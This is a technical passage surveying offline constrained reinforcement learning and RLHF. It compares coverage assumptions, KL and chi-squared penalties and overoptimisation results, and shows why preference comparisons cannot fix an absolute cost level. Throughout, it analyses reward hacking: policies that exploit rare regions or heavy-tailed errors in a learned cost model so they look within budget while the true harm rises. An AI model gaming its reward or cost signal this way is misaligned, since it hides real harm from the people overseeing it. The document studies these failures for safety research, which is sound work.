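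Mao (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions*, gives a similar example with rewards. From the starting state, an agent can earn the highest possible return by going right, or by going left and then left again. The data cover only the start and the state to its right. A learned policy goes left, then takes the wrong action at the next junction, where there are no data. It earns nothing, even though it chose an optimal action in every state the data cover. Mao concludes that we can know the learned policy performs well only if the data cover the paths it takes. The problem disappears if the best action in each state is better than all the others by a clear gap, because leaving the covered path is then no longer optimal.

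Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) explain a further difficulty with cost constraints in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*. Many methods raise or lower the Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on cost, according to the estimated cost of the current policy. They therefore need accurate estimates for every policy that training passes through, and the data may not cover all of those policies. In the rare-region example, a policy inside the region appears to be 10 units under budget, so training lowers λ when it should raise it. The algorithm of Hong and colleagues assumes all-policy coverage for this reason.

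Ko and colleagues avoid evaluating such policies by searching directly over density ratios that never exceed a cap C\*. They prove that the returned policy nearly meets the constraints, with an error per step of roughly

C\* · √(log(number of candidate functions and policies / δ) / n)

for n data points. Coverage is the expensive part of this formula. Doubling C\* takes four times as much data, whereas squaring the number of policies at most doubles the data required.

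The theorem certifies the policy that the algorithm returns while assuming coverage of only one optimal policy. But it also assumes that the algorithm's function class contains the value function of every candidate policy. Ko and colleagues call this second assumption strong and show that without it the method can settle on a policy that isn't optimal. Like Hong and colleagues, they treat the constraint signals as known functions and the dynamics as unknown. If ĉ replaced the known cost, the theorem would certify that the policy meets the learned constraint, but it would not bound the gap between J_ĉ and J_c.

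Even with the benchmark's own costs, methods that learn from fixed data often exceed the cost limit. Ko and colleagues compared eight methods on eight simulated control tasks. Two methods that estimate the long-run value of actions, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, had average costs of 3.1 and 3.8 times the limit. Their own method stayed under the limit on every task, averaging 0.3 times the limit, but its normalised reward was 0.30, compared with 0.74 for BCQ-Lag. BC-Safe, which imitates recorded behaviour, averaged 0.82 times the limit with a reward of 0.52.

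When people compare whole clips, data that cover the individual steps may not be enough either. Suppose that in every recorded clip, the car either both brakes hard and sounds its horn or does neither. Braking has a true cost of 0.3 and the horn has none, but the model assigns 0.3 to the horn and nothing to braking. It still predicts the right total for every clip, so no comparison reveals the mistake. The model then predicts no cost for a policy that brakes without the horn, although the data contain plenty of braking.

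*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that per-step coverage is insufficient in general for learning from comparisons of whole runs, and that the coverage coefficient for whole runs can be exponentially larger than the per-step one. For example, if a policy is twice as likely as the data to take each of the 20 actions in a run, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole run. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* gives a guarantee based on per-step coverage of the optimal policy, but the guarantee also depends on constants for how well the comparisons identify the underlying returns.

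### What would rule out the worst case?

A small average error can also be harmful when the errors are random, rather than placed where they do the most harm as in the rare-region example. Suppose the data are divided into 1,000 regions of equal probability, each with a true cost of 0.1 per step, and the model has an independent normal error in each region with standard deviation 0.02. The average absolute error is then about 0.016. A policy that settles in the region with the lowest predicted cost has a total learned cost of about 3.5 and a total true cost of 10.

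The density-ratio bound is 1,600 here, which is too far above the gap of 6.5 to be useful. The objection that the worst case can be far too pessimistic is correct. But the gap is also four times the 1.6 expected from the average error, because the policy favours choices with the lowest predicted cost.

Real errors are also unlikely to be the same size everywhere. *A Tutorial* explains that estimates have high variance for poorly represented state-action pairs, which leads algorithms to assign some of them unrealistically high values. For costs, the equivalent danger is a prediction that is too low. If an action never appears in the data, nothing in the data constrains its predicted cost. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses this fact to prove a lower bound, with environments that differ only in the rewards of missing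 actions and therefore produce identical datasets. Similarly, if two environments differ only in the cost of a missing action, any prediction of that cost will be wrong in at least one of them.

To exclude the worst case, a designer has to assume some structure in the errors or limit the policies. One natural assumption is that the error is smooth, meaning that it can't change quickly between similar situations. A large error at one point then implies sizeable errors around it, which raise the average. Suppose each situation is described by d numbers between 0 and 1, μ is uniform, and the error changes by at most 4 times the largest change in any of the numbers. An error of 1 at a point well inside the range then forces the average error to be at least 0.5^d/(d+1).

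With one number, this is 0.25, so a test showing η = 0.001 rules out such a point. With seven numbers it is just below 0.001, and with ten it is 0.00009, so the test no longer rules out such a point. Descriptions of road scenes and text use far more than ten numbers. Harm is often not smooth either, since moving a car by a centimetre can decide whether it hits a pedestrian.

Linearity is a stronger assumption, but it can bound a policy's error even when C_π is infinite. Suppose that speed is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the error is always proportional to speed, and the root mean square of speed in the data is 0.5. A policy that always drives at top speed then has an error of exactly twice the root-mean-square error on the data, even if the data contain no driving at top speed. With several features, the bound depends on how the policy's average features compare with the spread of features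 in the data. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) defines coverage in feature space in this way.

More generally, *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a coefficient that depends on the class of reward models. The coefficient is the largest ratio of two errors for any model in the class. The numerator is the model's average error in predicting the reward difference between a response from the policy and one from a baseline policy. The denominator is its root-mean-square error in predicting the difference between two responses drawn from the data. A smaller class allows fewer possible errors, so the coefficient is smaller.

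The guarantee depends on the errors having this form. If one of the features marks whether the car is in the rare region, the linear bound is 100 again. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) warns that applying linear bounds to the features of an arbitrary deep network can create false confidence.

Restricting the policies requires no assumption about the errors. Suppose a language model draws 16 responses from μ for each prompt and some rule picks one of them. Whatever the rule, no response becomes more than 16 times as likely as under μ, so C_π ≤ 16 and the gap is at most 16 × 0.001 = 0.016, which is a usable bound for a budget of 0.1. The rare-region example nearly reaches this bound, because at least one of the 16 responses falls in the region about 1.6 per cent of the time.

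Over several steps these factors can multiply. If a robot's policy can make each action up to 16 times as likely as in the data, it can make a sequence of three actions up to 4,096 times as likely. Methods that update the policy's weights usually don't cap this ratio, and instead penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

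## Does keeping the policy close to a reference policy restore the bound?

Staying close to a reference policy does restore a bound on the true cost, but the bound's usefulness depends on how one measures closeness. Language-model training usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can stay small even when the policy shifts a tenth of its time into a region where the cost model is badly wrong. The chi-squared divergence grows much faster in such cases and gives a better bound.

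Suppose the cost model's training examples come from running the reference policy π₀, so that μ is both the data distribution and the occupancy measure of π₀. If the two differ, the bounds below depend on the optimised policy's distance from the data distribution, which closeness to π₀ alone doesn't limit.

### Three distances and three bounds

With ν short for ν_π and w = ν/μ as before, the three distances are

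TV(ν, μ) = ½ · Σ |ν(s,a) − μ(s,a)|

KL(ν‖μ) = E_ν[log w]

χ²(ν‖μ) = E_μ[(w − 1)²] = E_ν[w] − 1.

Total variation (TV) is the share of probability that must be moved to turn μ into ν, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL and χ² are 0 when the distributions match and have no upper limit. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, in nats, while χ² averages the ratio itself. For a pair that is 1,000 times as frequent under the policy as in the data, the logarithm is only 6.9.

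Let Δ = c − ĉ be the amount by which the model underestimates the cost. The gap J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π) equals H · E_ν[Δ], and

E_ν[Δ] = E_μ[Δ] + (E_ν[Δ] − E_μ[Δ]).

The first term is the average underestimate on the data. Each distance gives a bound on the bracket.

For total variation, suppose all values of Δ lie in an interval of width R. Moving a unit of probability from one pair to another raises the mean of Δ by at most R, so the bracket is at most R · TV.

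The KL bound needs an assumption about large errors. Call Δ sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if E_μ[exp(t(Δ − E_μ[Δ]))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any function f, Jensen's inequality gives

log E_μ[e^f] ≥ log E_ν[e^f / w] ≥ E_ν[f] − KL(ν‖μ).

Setting f = t(Δ − E_μ[Δ]) with t > 0 and rearranging gives

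E_ν[Δ] − E_μ[Δ] ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). An error with range R always satisfies the assumption with σ = R/2, which gives R·√(KL/2). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use this form to bound how far a policy's expected reward can rise above the reference policy's.

For chi-squared, note that w − 1 has mean zero under μ, so subtracting a constant from Δ changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

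E_ν[Δ] − E_μ[Δ] = E_μ[(w − 1)(Δ − E_μ[Δ])] ≤ √(Var_μ(Δ) · χ²).

Putting the pieces together, the true cost satisfies

J_c(π) ≤ J_ĉ(π) + H · (E_μ[Δ] + D),

where D is R·TV, σ√(2·KL) or √(Var_μ(Δ)·χ²).

### How the bounds compare in the rare region

In the rare-region example, where the model misses a cost of 1 on 0.1 per cent of the data, the underestimate has a mean of 0.001, a range of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.032. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.27, more than eight times the standard deviation, because the condition has to allow for the rare error of 1.

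The table below applies the bounds with H = 100. In the first three rows, the policy shifts some of its time into the region and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. In the last row, the policy makes half of the reference behaviour 1.6 times as likely and the other half 0.4 times as likely, without singling out the region.

| Policy | KL (nats) | χ² | Actual gap | TV bound | KL bound | χ² bound |
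|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of time in the region | 0.014 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 10% of time in the region | 0.37 | 9.8 | 10 | 10 | 23 | 10 |
| All time in the region | 6.9 | 999 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Broad shift | 0.19 | 0.36 | at most 0.16 | 30 | 17 | 2.0 |

A policy that spends 10 per cent of its time in the region uses up the entire budget of 10 even if its learned cost is zero, and its KL divergence is only 0.37 nats. The total variation and chi-squared bounds are exact in the first three rows. Only the chi-squared bound is still useful for the broad shift, because it reflects how small the error is almost everywhere.

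For the KL bound to guarantee a gap of at most 2, a designer would have to keep the divergence below 0.0025 nats, or below 0.0007 nats if the designer knew only that the error has a range of 1. Even light selection exceeds these limits. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Aminian and colleagues give log N − 1 + 1/N as an upper bound on its KL divergence, which is 0.19 nats for two responses and 1.84 for sixteen. This upper bound is nearly exact when ties are rare.

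Best-of-16 also shows how much looser a bound can be when it uses only the KL divergence. For a one-step problem with the same errors, the cap of 16 on the density ratio limits the gap to 0.016. The chi-squared bound is 0.086, still within a budget of 0.1, but the KL bound is 0.52. A policy trained with a KL penalty could have the same KL divergence, 1.84 nats, with no cap on its density ratio.

### When the errors have heavy tails

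If the errors are not sub-Gaussian, even a KL divergence close to zero may guarantee nothing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Their theorem starts from any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, it gives another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the original. The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to k/t, for some constant k. It keeps relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. Values above t now add at least k to the mean, since k/t times t is k. The KL divergence is roughly

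(k/t) · log[(k/t) / P(X > t)].

Suppose an error X exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and take k = 10, so that the construction raises the mean error by at least 10. With t = 1,000, it raises the probability of exceeding t from one in a billion to 1 per cent, at a divergence of about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats for at least the same rise in the mean. Raising the threshold doesn't shrink the divergence in this way when the tail is exponential, with P(X > t) = e^(−t), because the divergence stays near 10 nats however high the threshold.

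Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by changing each response's probability based only on its score. The divergence between the resulting policy and the reference policy then equals the divergence between their score distributions.

A cost constraint can fail in the same way if the learned cost has a heavy lower tail. Suppose the reference policy has a true cost of 15, the budget is 10 and true costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step. A policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference can then have an arbitrarily low learned cost, so it meets the learned constraint even though its true cost stays at about 15. If the true cost has a heavy upper tail that the learned cost doesn't capture, a tiny divergence can also make the true cost arbitrarily high.

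The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They expect trouble when engineers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target, because making rare errors more extreme can then raise the policy's score more than improving its responses would.

They also tested two open reward models for language. In most of the tests, the scores looked approximately normal. An automated search of the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, found no string that would let a policy raise its average score much while staying close to the reference policy. Producing the best string 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is some evidence against heavy tails in those models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible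 strings.

The theorem doesn't apply when both learned and true costs lie between 0 and 1. The error then has a range of at most 2, so the KL bound goes to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues therefore recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards to prevent the problem. They warn that clipping can introduce its own errors, since clipped rewards give a trading agent no incentive to avoid enormous losses. Similarly, a car's cost function capped at the level of a minor collision penalises a fatal collision no more heavily.

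The practical problem shown in the table remains even when costs are bounded. If the rare region had a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, no ordinary test would find it. Yet a policy could spend 10 per cent of its time there at a KL divergence of 1.06 nats, up from 0.37. The chi-squared divergence would rise from 9.8 to about 10,000.

Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true reward without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. They concede that independence seems to fail in practice. It fails in the rare region, where the model's errors fall exactly where the true cost is highest. It also isn't enough for the model to be right on average at each level of true quality. In one of their examples, the model makes random errors on responses of middling quality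 and none on very good or very bad ones. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with errors that happen to raise their scores, so selecting more strongly for high scores stops improving quality.

### Penalising chi-squared instead

Maximising a learned score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor, the density ratio, that is proportional to exp(score/β). With a chi-squared penalty, this ratio rises only linearly with the score. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares how large the ratio can get when scores lie between 0 and R. Up to constants, it can reach exp(R/β) under KL but only 1 + R/β under the paper's penalty, which adds the KL and chi-squared divergences. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

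Suppose the reference model gives an unsafe response with probability 0.001, and unsafe responses get a learned score 1 higher than all others because the cost model misses the harm. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives an unsafe response 96 per cent of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty with the same β, and with the factor of ½ that Huang and colleagues include in their definition of χ², the best policy does so 1.1 per cent of the time. If unsafe responses have a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, only the second policy is within budget.

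A stronger KL penalty, with β = 0.42, also keeps unsafe responses to 1.1 per cent, but it interferes more with harmless improvements than the chi-squared penalty does. For a prompt with two equally common responses, one of which scores 0.1 higher, optimisation under the stronger KL penalty raises the probability of the higher-scoring response from 50 to 56 per cent. Under the chi-squared penalty, it rises to 75 per cent.

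Huang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO compares responses through log w, and χPO replaces this with w + log w. The analysis treats a response as a single action and makes these assumptions:

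- People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R.
- The annotated pairs come from the reference policy.
- The class of policies contains the best policy under the combined penalty.
- The rewards that the policies imply differ by at most V between any two responses to the same prompt.

With n comparisons and a suitable β, the true reward of the trained policy then falls short of any chosen comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

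V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(number of policies/δ) / n),

with probability 1 − δ, where C is the average density ratio of π*. So the theorem needs only single-policy coverage, whereas the guarantees for DPO depend on all-policy coverage.

The factor e^(2R) is 7.4 for R = 1 but 22,000 for R = 5, and Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model. The best β also depends on C and on the true rewards, and they do not know how to choose it from data. The theorem also does not bound expected cost separately. If the reward is helpfulness minus a multiple of harm, the guarantee covers only the combined total, so extra helpfulness can still offset extra harm.

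Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, cover problems with many steps. They require only that the learned and true rewards have a correlation r > 0 under the reference policy, and they define reward hacking as optimisation of the learned reward that makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. Their result also works for costs. Rescale both costs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under μ, and call them z and ẑ. The difference r·z − ẑ then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², so the Cauchy–Schwarz step above gives

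E_ν[r·z − ẑ] ≤ √((1 − r²) · χ²).

In the original units, with standard deviations σ_c and σ_ĉ, this becomes

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π₀) + (σ_c/r) · [ (J_ĉ(π) − J_ĉ(π₀))/σ_ĉ + H·√((1 − r²)·χ²) ].

If a reference policy has a true cost of 5, σ_c = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.95, and training leaves the learned cost unchanged, then the trained policy's true cost is at most 7.1 when χ² = 0.1. A policy that drops half of the reference behaviour and doubles the rest has χ² = 1, which raises the bound to 11.6, above the budget. Even with a correlation of 0.95, which would usually count as excellent, the policy can change only a little before the bound exceeds the budget.

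The cost model can be arbitrarily wrong where the reference policy never goes, but χ² is infinite for any policy that goes there. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy beats the reference policy on both the learned and the true reward, but the theorem's bound cannot certify an improvement for any policy.

### Similar actions can lead to different states

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that comparing action distributions is the same as comparing occupancy measures for a chatbot that answers each prompt once. But in longer tasks, small changes in a policy's actions can greatly change how often it visits each state.

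Suppose a car chooses between a main road and a back street at its first step and then stays on that road. The reference policy always chooses the main road, the trained policy always chooses the back street, and they act identically in every other state. With γ = 0.99, the first step accounts for 1 per cent of the discounted time, so the average per-step total variation over the reference policy's states is 0.01. But the two policies put the car on different roads from the second step on, so their state distributions differ by 0.99. If the back street has a cost of 1 per step that the model misses, the true cost rises by 99.

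This is the worst case, since an average per-step total variation of α can shift the state distribution by at most αγ/(1−γ). Limiting the total variation to 0.01 in every state is stricter than limiting the average to 0.01. Applying the overlap argument that Lobel and Parr use for simulators, at least 0.99ᵗ of the state distribution still matches after t steps. The shift is then at most about 0.50, which could still add 50 to the true cost.

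Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based on the average divergence between action distributions can rule out reward hacking in general. Their result covers KL, chi-squared and the other divergences of the same family, under any increasing rescaling. In the proof, the reference policy has a probability of 1 − γ at each step of moving from one state to a worse state that it can never leave. The trained policy doubles this probability. With γ = 0.99, the probability rises from 1 to 2 per cent, a change of only 0.004 nats of KL divergence per step. But in a run that starts in the better state, the share of discounted time spent in the worse state rises from 50 to 66 per cent.

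They found the same effect in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the learned objective put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range over time.

They penalised occupancy directly by training a second neural network to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart and using its output to estimate the density ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five runs in three simulators, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

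| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL between occupancies | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| χ² between occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In glucose control, switching from actions to occupancies made far more difference than switching from KL to chi-squared. In language-model training, where occupancy makes no difference, the score was 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 9.16 with no penalty. The reference model scored 16.37. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty.

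These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which a designer who can't observe the true reward wouldn't know. The network also only estimates the density ratio, so the theorem doesn't certify the trained policies.

### Overoptimisation in language models

The classic measurements of this problem in language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. This model labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy reward models and scored the policies optimised against those proxies. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to √KL and then declined.

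With d = √KL, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has disappeared once the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. In principle, a designer could stop at the peak. But finding it requires the gold reward, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

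*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods like DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula, so the results don't specifically support the logarithm. The curves describe averages in particular experiments and give no bound for a new model.

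Later methods try to keep the policy near the reward model's training data instead of near the initial policy. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, model the distribution of the next token in that data. They call a token supported if it has positive probability there, given the preceding text. During training, unsupported tokens receive the lowest possible value. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, those tokens keep their ordinary values. They prove that the method then improves the policy at each step until it reaches the best supported one, as judged by the learned reward.

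Support predicts where the reward model is accurate. In comparisons with the initial model's responses, it agreed with a gold model 75.9 per cent of the time when responses contained only supported tokens. Agreement fell to 58.1 per cent when responses contained an unsupported token, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

However, staying within the reference policy's support doesn't limit the density ratio. The rare region is within the support, for example, so a policy could put all its probability there. A neural network also gives almost every token some positive probability, so in practice the method needs a probability cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 per cent, a single token can become up to 100 times as likely, and a response of 200 tokens up to 10^400 times as likely.

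Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive the previous section's root-mean-square bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound multiplies √(1 + χ²), the root mean square of w, by the root-mean-square error on the training data. Here χ² measures the distance from the reward model's training distribution over prompts and responses. Applied to costs, the bound is never tighter than E_μ[Δ] + √(Var_μ(Δ)·χ²), but it doesn't require the mean and variance of Δ separately.

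They also show that √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. Keeping the policy close to the reference policy limits only the factor for responses. If users send very different prompts from those in the training data, the error can grow even when the policy hasn't changed. With a factor of 2 for prompts and 3 for responses, a root-mean-square error of 0.03 on the training data allows a gap of up to 0.18, which is above a budget of 0.1.

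Engineers often clip the log density ratio to keep the KL estimate stable, and Tang and colleagues treat this clipping as a further source of error. If the log ratio is clipped at 5, a response that has become 150 times as likely receives the same penalty as one that has become 20,000 times as likely, although the second can weaken the bound far more.

More prompts and sampled responses reduce the error in estimating the learned reward, but not the error of the reward model itself. Tang and colleagues point out that pairwise preference labels typically aren't enough to calculate the mean squared error in their bound, because that error compares the learned reward with the true one.

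## Can preference comparisons fix an absolute level of cost?

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot fix an absolute level of cost, however many are collected. The Bradley–Terry model uses only cost differences, so adding an amount k(x) to the cost of every response to a prompt x leaves every predicted choice unchanged. But it changes every policy's expected cost by E[k(x)]. A budget such as "average cost at most 0" therefore has no meaning until something other than these comparisons sets the zero point.

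Suppose a language model receives two prompts equally often and can give either a cautious or a detailed answer to each. On the first prompt, 88 per cent of people judge the detailed answer more harmful, which corresponds to a cost difference of 2. On the second, 95 per cent do, which corresponds to a difference of 3. Two cost models fit these choices equally well.

| | Prompt 1, cautious | Prompt 1, detailed | Prompt 2, cautious | Prompt 2, detailed | Mean cost of always giving detail |
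|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Model B | −3 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −0.5 |

Model B is model A with k = −2 on the second prompt. With a budget of 0, a policy that always gives detail is unsafe under A and safe under B. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the models, because both predict the same choices.

The offset k(x) affects the trained policy only through the Lagrange multiplier λ. At any fixed λ, training produces the same policy under A and B, because k(x) changes the cost of every answer to a prompt equally. But training adjusts λ by comparing the average cost with the budget, and the offset changes that average. Under B, λ falls to zero and the policy gives detail every time.

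A fitted network outputs a definite level, but that level comes from its starting weights and the training procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a comparison-trained model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and not reading its raw score as an absolute value. Asking people to compare answers to different prompts would help, because it could reduce k(x) to a single constant, but it would not remove that constant.

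### The same problem over many steps

In sequential tasks, people often compare whole runs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what such comparisons leave open. They treat rewards, but the result carries over to costs. Take any function Φ of the state and define a new cost

c′(s,a,s′) = c(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

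where s′ is the next state. This change is known as potential shaping. Over a run, each γΦ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s) of the following step, and the discounted total changes by −Φ(s₀) alone. If Φ has the same value in every starting state, all runs shift by the same amount and every comparison stays as it was. Skalse and colleagues prove that even infinitely many comparisons leave exactly this freedom, apart from the costs of transitions that can never occur.

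With γ = 0.99 and Φ = 5 everywhere, the new cost is lower by 0.05 at each step and by 5 over a run. A policy with a true cost of 12 then has a learned cost of 7, so it appears to meet a budget of 10. If people only compare runs that begin in the same state, Φ can also differ between starting states, and −Φ(s₀) corresponds to k(x).

Comparing clips of equal length doesn't remove a constant error per step, because the error adds the same amount to both clips, but comparing clips of different lengths can. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of clips of every length, including empty ones, determine the cost of every possible transition. Comparing a single step with an empty clip shows whether the step is worse than nothing happening, which sets the zero point of the cost scale.

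### The scale comes from the assumed noise

A choice model also needs an assumption about how consistent people are. Suppose the log-odds of an annotator judging A costlier than B are κ·[c(A) − c(B)], where a larger κ means more consistent judgements. Fitting the standard model, which sets κ to 1, then gives κ·c instead of c. If the true difference is 1.5, annotators with κ = 2 identify the costlier option 95 per cent of the time, and the learned difference is 3. With κ = 0.5, the figures are 68 per cent and 0.75.

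Skalse and colleagues point out that how often annotators make mistakes indicates how far apart two options are in cost, since people err more often when the options are close. Perfect annotators would reveal less, because costs ten times as large would fit their choices equally well.

Multiplying every cost by the same positive factor doesn't change whether a policy meets a budget of exactly 0, provided that the zero is right. A factor that varies between prompts can. Suppose a policy's responses to two equally common prompts have true costs of −1 and 1.5, for a mean of 0.25. If annotators have κ = 1 on the first prompt and κ = 0.5 on the second, the learned costs are −1 and 0.75. The mean becomes −0.125, so the policy appears to meet the budget because annotators found its harmful response harder to judge.

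One response is to learn the noise too. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which each response has a mean score m and a standard deviation s across judgements. They show that comparisons alone can't determine either the level of m or the common scale of m and s. Their remedy is to ask two further questions about each response, namely whether its score exceeds a threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles that match the two shares of "yes" answers, then

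s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and m = τ₁ + s·z₁.

The score here is a cost, with thresholds at 0 and 2. If 84 per cent of judgements put a response above 0 and 16 per cent put it above 2, then z₁ = 1, z₂ = −1, s = 1 and m = 1. If the shares are instead 84 and 50 per cent, m and s are both 2. A single threshold at 0 couldn't separate these cases, because the share above it is 84 per cent in both.

In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from other reward models or from language-model judges, and placed the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores. This is enough to identify their statistical model, but it doesn't tie the zero to any particular amount of harm, because the score at a given percentile depends on the dataset.

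### Four ways to fix the zero

Safe RLHF combines comparisons with safe-or-unsafe labels. For each pair, let y₊ be the response that annotators judged more harmful and y₋ the other, and let h₊ and h₋ be their labels, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), Dai and colleagues choose the cost model C that minimises

−E[log σ(C(y₊,x) − C(y₋,x))] − E[log σ(h₊·C(y₊,x)) + log σ(h₋·C(y₋,x))].

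The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second is smaller when harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs, so adding k(x) now changes the loss. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as one more comparison, against an imaginary response that lies on the border between harmful and harmless and has cost 0.

This assumes that annotators use the same border between safe and unsafe responses, and that they apply it as consistently as they compare two real responses. The instructions help because they define a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Even so, the crowdworkers' agreement rate on safety was only 66.5 per cent.

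Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because K responses to a prompt yield K(K−1)/2 pairs but only K labels. In their example, one safe response has a cost of −0.9, and annotators always judge a second safe response to be more harmful. With about five responses, the best-fitting cost of the second rises to 0.1, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe.

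But Pandit and colleagues' calculation counts each label once per response, whereas the loss above counts it again in every pair. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels for the second response, its best-fitting cost is −0.45, so it is still classified as safe. The objection applies to engineers who weight the two kinds of data as the calculation does.

In their own method, Pandit and colleagues replace comparisons with absolute labels. They train a classifier on these labels and use its predicted probability of "unsafe" as the cost. This makes the budget easy to interpret, because if the probabilities are accurate, an average cost of 0.02 means that annotators would label 2 per cent of responses unsafe. The annotators must be able to apply a fixed standard, and Pandit and colleagues make this simpler by labelling any potentially harmful information unsafe, whatever the user's intent.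 The method also treats all unsafe responses alike, however severe the harm.

The evidence on which approach trains better policies is mixed. Dai and colleagues found that using a classifier's raw outputs as the cost was much less effective at reducing harm than using their combined model. Pandit and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred their method to existing ones in about 60 per cent of comparisons, but the method changed the training objective as well as the cost model.

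Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every response they are shown. A response's score is then its log-odds of being chosen over the option to reject, so a response that scores zero is just acceptable. They warn that acceptability depends on the prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they would reject in a factual answer.

That makes an average hard to interpret. Suppose a medical answer has a harm of 1 against a tolerance of 0.5, and a story has a harm of 4 against a tolerance of 5. Subtracting the tolerances gives costs of 0.5 and −1, with a mean of −0.25. But the mean harm is 2.5, which would exceed an absolute budget of 2.

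Rejections also have to stay in the data in their natural proportion. If annotators reject everything 40 per cent of the time and engineers thin these cases to 20 per cent, Rho and Lee's formula shows that every response's score rises by

log(0.8/0.6) − log(0.2/0.4) = 0.98.

A response that people would accept only 27 per cent of the time now appears borderline. Some datasets lose all information about whether a response is acceptable. Rho and Lee note that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public collection of comparisons, could answer "neither response is valid", but those cases were excluded during preprocessing.

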